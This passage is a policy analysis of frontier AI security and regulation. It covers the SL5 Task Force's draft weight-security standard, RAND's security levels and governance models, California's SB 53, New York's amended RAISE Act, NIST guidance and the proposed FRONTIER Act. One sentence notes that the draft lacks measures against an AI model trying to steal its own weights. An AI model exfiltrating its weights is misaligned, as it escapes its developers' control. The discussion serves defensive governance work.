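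The draft assumes attacks comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for a company whose models are close to automating AI research, because other states would then have strong reasons to steal or sabotage them. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI was aiming for March 2028, so the security could easily arrive after the models that need it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the project behind the draft, describes this as likely unless something changes.

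The draft does not yet include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, including the US Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which later versions are to add. It has no measures specific to a model that tries to steal its own weights, though its defences against spies would also help there. It requires each store of weights to be kept in a single building and large transfers to be made by couriers with encrypted drives. These rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

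The draft would be of limited use to the invented developer, which sells access to its model through its own website and a cloud partner. An SL5 network has no outside connections, so it suits models that a company uses internally. If the developer aimed for SL3, it would need an equally precise document for that level, which the draft does not provide.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

The draft also covers research that could help a rival build a comparable model. RAND has extended its levels to algorithmic insights, which gives some idea of how well they work for such knowledge. Protecting this knowledge is important because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

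Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, so limiting data flow cannot contain them. The people RAND consulted rated obtaining insights through people as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. RAND's central defence is therefore compartmentalisation, giving each person and system only part of the knowledge. At levels 4 and 5, this could involve isolated offices, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, and thinks companies may need government help.

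The ranking of attackers applies well to insights, since the same criminals and states want both insights and weights. RAND lets a company aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. Insights are harder to audit, because an auditor can establish who opened a document but not what they told a friend. A claim to have reached level 4 for insights therefore deserves less confidence than the same claim for weights, even if the company's records are equally good.

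### Six authors and a hundred advisers

The SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote the draft. Lisa Thiergart and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, led the task force and are among the draft's six authors. The group had about 40 members in May 2025, when Thiergart described it in her talk *Security*, and its technical track alone had 100 people by March 2026. They included security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators.

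The draft thanks 19 contributors by name, including four Anthropic employees, OpenAI's head of security, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. The contributors do not necessarily endorse the text. The draft names no funder. Foresight Institute's profile page *Lisa Thiergart* lists the task force under "AI for Security" for 2026, but that does not establish who paid for the work.

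The task force took about a year after its founding to produce a first draft, while CEN and CENELEC needed 41 months for EN 18286. That comparison favours the task force, because its draft is incomplete and has no legal effect. NIST's own work on AI security is a closer comparison. In 2025 NIST expected to have an AI overlay for the same catalogue within six months to a year, according to Biometric Update's *NIST update to 800-53 with focus on AI risks*. NIST published a concept paper that August, and in February 2026 it was still collecting comments on an outline for predictive AI. The task force published all 43 of its controls the following month.

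NIST's job is harder in one respect, because it holds public workshops and invites comments from anyone before it issues a draft. It is easier in another, because NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation has already implemented the catalogue's moderate baseline, which is far below SL5. Despite the extra consultation, NIST's overlays are voluntary too.

The SL5 draft is easy to revise. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, invite outsiders to comment at the bottom of each control's page, and they updated the text in June. If a researcher finds a flaw in the rule on encryption devices, the authors can correct it without waiting for a vote by national standards bodies. But because six people can rewrite the text, a company about to spend billions on a data centre may hesitate to build to it.

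Keeping the group small also sacrificed some legitimacy. Unlike CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, the group names its contributors, but its two tracks consist of AI companies, their suppliers, security specialists and government representatives. The draft's rules would heavily affect people outside those groups. Every employee would have to complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Staff at the middle clearance would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those at the highest would face restrictions after leaving the company. The draft leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring. A trade union or privacy group would have had good reason to take part in these decisions.

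There is little sign that companies weakened the draft, which is much stricter than their current practice. But they had little reason to weaken a text that binds nobody. If a government made it compulsory, the same companies would have to pay for the shielded buildings it requires, and their influence over the next version would matter much more.

### Who should do the audit

A government official has to accredit the rooms the US government builds for handling secret intelligence. The SL5 draft borrows the construction rules for such rooms but lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager do the accrediting. It lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

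Experience in other industries suggests that self-assessment gives little assurance. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared US security rules for industries including nuclear power, electricity, health care and payment cards. Defence contractors once certified their own cybersecurity. In 2019 auditors examined a sample and found that some did not even use multifactor authentication, and the Defense Department now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of the federal rules on patient data. When they began auditing a sample of organisations, they found widespread non-compliance.

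Outside checks can fail too. Some scanning tools that assessors used for the payment card standard missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Regulators may also lack staff. The number of investigators enforcing the rules on patient data fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose.

The electricity industry's experience is the most relevant to a voluntary standard like the SL5 draft. The industry's association wrote reliability standards, but some companies did not fully follow them. The association asked for legal powers, and Congress provided them in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. A later government review still found that the industry's cybersecurity standards fell short of best practice.

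Government standards become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security did not update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the programme expired in 2023.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produced the best security, because companies publish too little about it. Their lessons are therefore mostly about compliance, which is easier to observe than whether the rules keep attackers out.

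### RAND's four models

From these cases, Mitch and colleagues developed four ways to govern the security of frontier AI in the United States.

| Model | Who checks | What failure costs | Security RAND expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards | Federal inspectors and government hackers | Fines, suspension of training or release, bad publicity | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An accredited assessor, then a federal office | Government business | Medium |
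| Certification by an industry consortium | An accredited auditor, then a committee of the consortium | The certificate, and bad publicity | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nothing beyond market pressure | Low |

The first model needs a new law that would sort developers by the computing power used to train their AI models, with the strictest duties above 10^26 operations. These developers would have to meet fixed requirements at roughly SL3 and broader goals at SL3 to SL4. The worst violations could cost $10 million plus $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2% of annual revenue. The second model would tie security to the sensitivity of the government's data. It is the only one for which RAND specifies SL5, which would apply to AI models that handle secret or top-secret information.

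In the fourth model, companies would set their own rules, but the government could help them develop standards, share intelligence about attackers, test their defences and vet their staff. Help with vetting could matter a great deal at SL5, because a private company cannot investigate an applicant as thoroughly as a government can.

The models differ in how quickly they could start and adapt. Congress would have to pass a law before the first could begin, and regulators might then struggle to keep detailed rules current. RAND proposes combining fixed requirements with goals, such as keeping state hackers away from the weights, that stay valid when methods of attack change. Authorisation for federal use could start sooner because it builds on existing procurement rules. But the existing programme for approving cloud services, which it would extend, has been so slow that some agencies used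 unapproved services. A consortium could probably update its standards fastest.

The consortium is also the most exposed to capture. Developers would sit on the committees that write the requirements and decide who passes, while government representatives would have no vote. Independent auditors and a neutral panel for disputes would limit the developers' control, but RAND still expects commercial interests to weaken the standard. Under authorisation for federal use, the developer would choose its assessor, as the breast implant manufacturer PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, though a federal office would make the final decision. The first model relies on government inspectors and protects employees who report violations. Its weakness is that officials know less than the companies and may come to depend on their advice.

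The small number of frontier developers strengthens the case for government inspection. The rules on patient data cover more than a million organisations, too many for government inspectors to visit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

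Suppose the invented developer says that thirty people can reach its weights when ninety can. Under the first model, an inspector would compare its security plan with its access logs and could give it 30 days to fix a critical failure. Under the fourth, an outsider might never check the claim. The first model would also stop the developer from choosing its own security level, since a board appointed by the president would set the thresholds. But computing power is a rough guide to danger. If the developer had trained its AI model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, the AI model would fall into the middle tier, even though it can help people make biological weapons.

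### Who uses the standard so far

No frontier developer has publicly committed to meeting the SL5 draft, no government requires it, and its use is still experimental. *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS, reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Thiergart now runs the work as a separate organisation, which plans another version of the standard and wants to develop voluntary industry standards with NIST and the developers. A working prototype would provide evidence the draft lacks, such as how much the isolation slows researchers down.

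RAND's original levels have been cited more widely. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary guide, cites them but directs developers to NIST's general cybersecurity documents for basic protection, so a company can follow that advice without choosing a level.

Some proposals in the United States now favour something close to RAND's first model. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. Independent examiners would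 then work inside the companies. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels. The SL5 Task Force took twice as long to produce a partial draft for one level.

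## US laws that refer to standards without presuming compliance

California and New York have laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Both mention standards, but neither names one or presumes that a company's safeguards are adequate because it follows a standard. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later.

### What California makes a developer publish

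The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The first is incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Others include capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, and reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model.

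SB 53 doesn't define any of these kinds of yardstick or set a test of adequacy. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) told legislators that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The committee read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

If a developer's framework didn't mention standards, the state's Attorney General could argue that the document was incomplete and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. It would probably be enough for the developer to write that it had reviewed the available standards, found none that suited its models and relied on its own methods. The Attorney General could answer that a company can't describe how it incorporates standards if it incorporates none, but the committee's phrase "whether and how" favours the developer.

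### Why citing a standard can cost a developer

Under the EU's presumption of conformity, if a company follows a cited standard, the authorities have to prove that it broke the law. Citing a standard under SB 53 mainly adds to the company's obligations, because a large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. Suppose the invented developer is large enough for SB 53 to apply and commits itself to testing its misuse filters by a NIST guide before every release. It would then break the law by skipping a test, even though the guide is otherwise voluntary. A violation would be much harder to prove against a rival that promised only to "take account of" the guide.

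Following a standard gives the developer little legal protection. SB 53 excuses a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, and having used a recognised test might help to show that. The company is not excused for breaking its own framework. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws intact. If victims of an attack sued for negligence, a court could treat the use of a standard as evidence of reasonable care, though usually not conclusive evidence.

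The developer must also meet the numbers it sets for itself. If its framework requires filters to block 95 of 100 attempts, it may release a model only if the filters block at least that many. But it may lower the requirement to 90 if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. For the smallest company covered, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would cost the same company about $15 million.

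SB 53 requires no audit. If a developer promised in its framework that only thirty people could access the model weights, but ninety could, the Attorney General might well learn of it only from an employee. The act protects staff who work on such risks from retaliation for reporting violations. A theft of the weights might also go unreported, since the developer has to report one only if it leads to death or injury.

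### When a federal rule can replace the state's

One clause of SB 53 does resemble a presumption of conformity. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document is "deemed in compliance with this section to the extent that" it meets the document's standards.

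"Deemed" is stronger than "presumed". An EU authority can rebut a presumption with evidence about a particular company, whereas California's remedy is to revoke the designation for everyone, which it must do if the federal rules no longer qualify. The clause is also harsher in that a developer that chooses a federal document and then falls short of it violates SB 53, even if the document was only guidance. A company in the EU that departs from a harmonised standard can still prove that it meets the law in another way.

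The clause applies only to the section on incidents, which requires a report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. No federal document could therefore establish, under this clause, that the hypothetical developer's filters are adequate.

SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to take widely accepted standards into account when it recommends, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. New definitions could change which companies have to publish a framework, but not how good the safeguards in it must be.

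### How New York dropped its test

New York once had something closer to a legal test of adequacy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" and banned them from deploying a model that would create such a risk. They also had to review their safety protocols every year in light of industry best practices.

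The 2025 text named no standard either, but it would have let a court decide whether a company's safeguards were appropriate. New York's attorney general could have argued that filters that let through two in every hundred weapons requests were not appropriate, whatever pass mark the company had chosen. The company could have cited a standard it had followed, and the state could have cited a stricter one that the company had ignored.

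Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the ban on deployment. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) still uses "appropriate" and "reasonable", but for matters such as when a developer should update its framework and whether a false statement was excusable.

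New York's new text copies California's list of subjects, including the words on standards, but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each one. A single vague sentence about standards is therefore more likely to fail to meet the requirement in New York.

Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment changed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds the core transparency requirements largely intact, while Cooley describes a substantial overhaul. The transparency duties did largely survive, but the loss of the other duties matters more for judging safeguards. Cooley also says the amendment deleted an annual independent audit and whistleblower protections, but the 2025 bill that the amendment repealed contains neither.

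The amendment lets developers follow federal rules instead of filing the state's incident reports, much as California does, but they must send New York copies of their federal reports. The amendment also cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier size, so a first violation can now cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements, a power that California lacks. The department has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office could perhaps make each developer list the standards it follows and explain any departures. A rule requiring filters to stop 99 of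 100 attempts would probably exceed the office's powers, because the act no longer requires any particular level of safety.

### What a developer could cite today

A developer looking for a national standard could cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is a voluntary general guide, or NIST's catalogue of security controls. ISO/IEC 42001 is an obvious international standard, although it concerns how an organisation manages AI. The EU's Code of Practice might count as industry-consensus best practice, at least for the companies that signed it. None of these sets a limit on how many weapons requests a developer's filters may let through.

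NIST's work on frontier models comes from a center that began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center has evaluated individual models, including models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and has published several documents that a framework could cite.

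| Document | Status | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidelines on misuse (NIST AI 800-1) | Second draft, January 2025 | Managing the risk that people misuse powerful models |
| NIST AI 800-2 | First draft, January 2026 | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published | Statistical analysis of test results |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Published | Practices and difficulties in monitoring AI after release |
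| Key practices for incident readiness and response | Published | Incidents while developers train and evaluate highly capable AI |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027 | Measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from AI |

The draft on uplift is the most relevant to the hypothetical developer's first decision, whether its model has reached a capability threshold. The company could compare how far people with modest training get with and without the model. It could then repeat the comparison with the filters running to see how much uplift remains, but someone would still have to decide how much uplift is acceptable.

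NIST's draft on benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a narrower use. It describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective. Its introduction, quoted in comments by researchers at Princeton University, focuses on measuring what models can do, although many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. A company could use the practices to report its score of 98 more honestly. They would help less with an attacker who keeps changing tactics, because an automated benchmark usually has a fixed set of tasks.

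In a 2026 report on how to evaluate whether AI standards achieve their goals, NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently need standards. NIST (2026) reported in February that an international network of government AI institutes had reached only a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations.

Weight security may get a national standard sooner. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists creating technical standards for high-security AI data centres among the agency's tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan. The plan also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. A developer that promises to follow the latest version of a NIST document therefore lets whichever administration is in office revise part of the developer's own framework.

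For now, RAND's levels are the outside benchmark that some developers' frameworks cite for weight security. A company could cite them under SB 53 as a best practice, but it would have trouble showing an industry consensus behind them because few frameworks use the numbered levels.

### The price of an open choice

California's approach has an advantage while testing methods are immature. SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor approved it, because nobody had to wait for a committee to finish a standard. If researchers publish a better test for weapons filters, a developer can adopt it immediately. In the EU, a cited standard with an outdated test would keep giving companies a presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew or restricted the citation.

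The public can also see which standards a developer chooses. SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, moved away from direct mandates and relied on transparency instead, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must publish their whole frameworks, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and security, while signatories of the EU's Code publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A journalist or a rival could therefore see that one company cites a demanding standard and another cites none.

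But a developer can use the same freedom to pick an easy standard. The hypothetical developer could truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and many readers would take it as evidence about the filters. The penalties also encourage vagueness, because a promise to run a specific test is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" best practices. SB 53 probably works best with developers that already want to be precise.

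Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the results. The standards could turn the industry's own commitments into minimum safety measures. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, considered the RAISE Act a better model because it gave the public recourse against companies with poor safeguards. New York removed that provision four months later. Agencies that can set minimum standards could stop a developer from choosing the weakest one, but they would need tests that nobody has yet agreed on.

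### What Congress might change

The federal government may override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. "Standard" here means one set of rules for the whole country, and a company could not test a filter against it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

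Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's idea of a published framework but would give developers less freedom over its contents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements would have to address how developers incorporate "widely-accepted" practices and methods, so the Under Secretary could presumably name a NIST document. Large developers would also need an annual outside audit of whether they follow their own frameworks.

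The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a second check, in which licensed verifiers independent of the industry would assess whether their safeguards are adequate. Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods, so the developer would not choose them and the law would not prescribe a single test. The Under Secretary could license a verifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It could also lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

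The bill also defines how much risk may remain, which SB 53, the AI Act and the Code of Practice do not. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $20 billion and a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if better filters could cut the chance to 0.1% at little cost. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people who would die in an attack are not the ones who benefit. It gives no method for valuing the benefits or the risk, so two licensed verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same filters.
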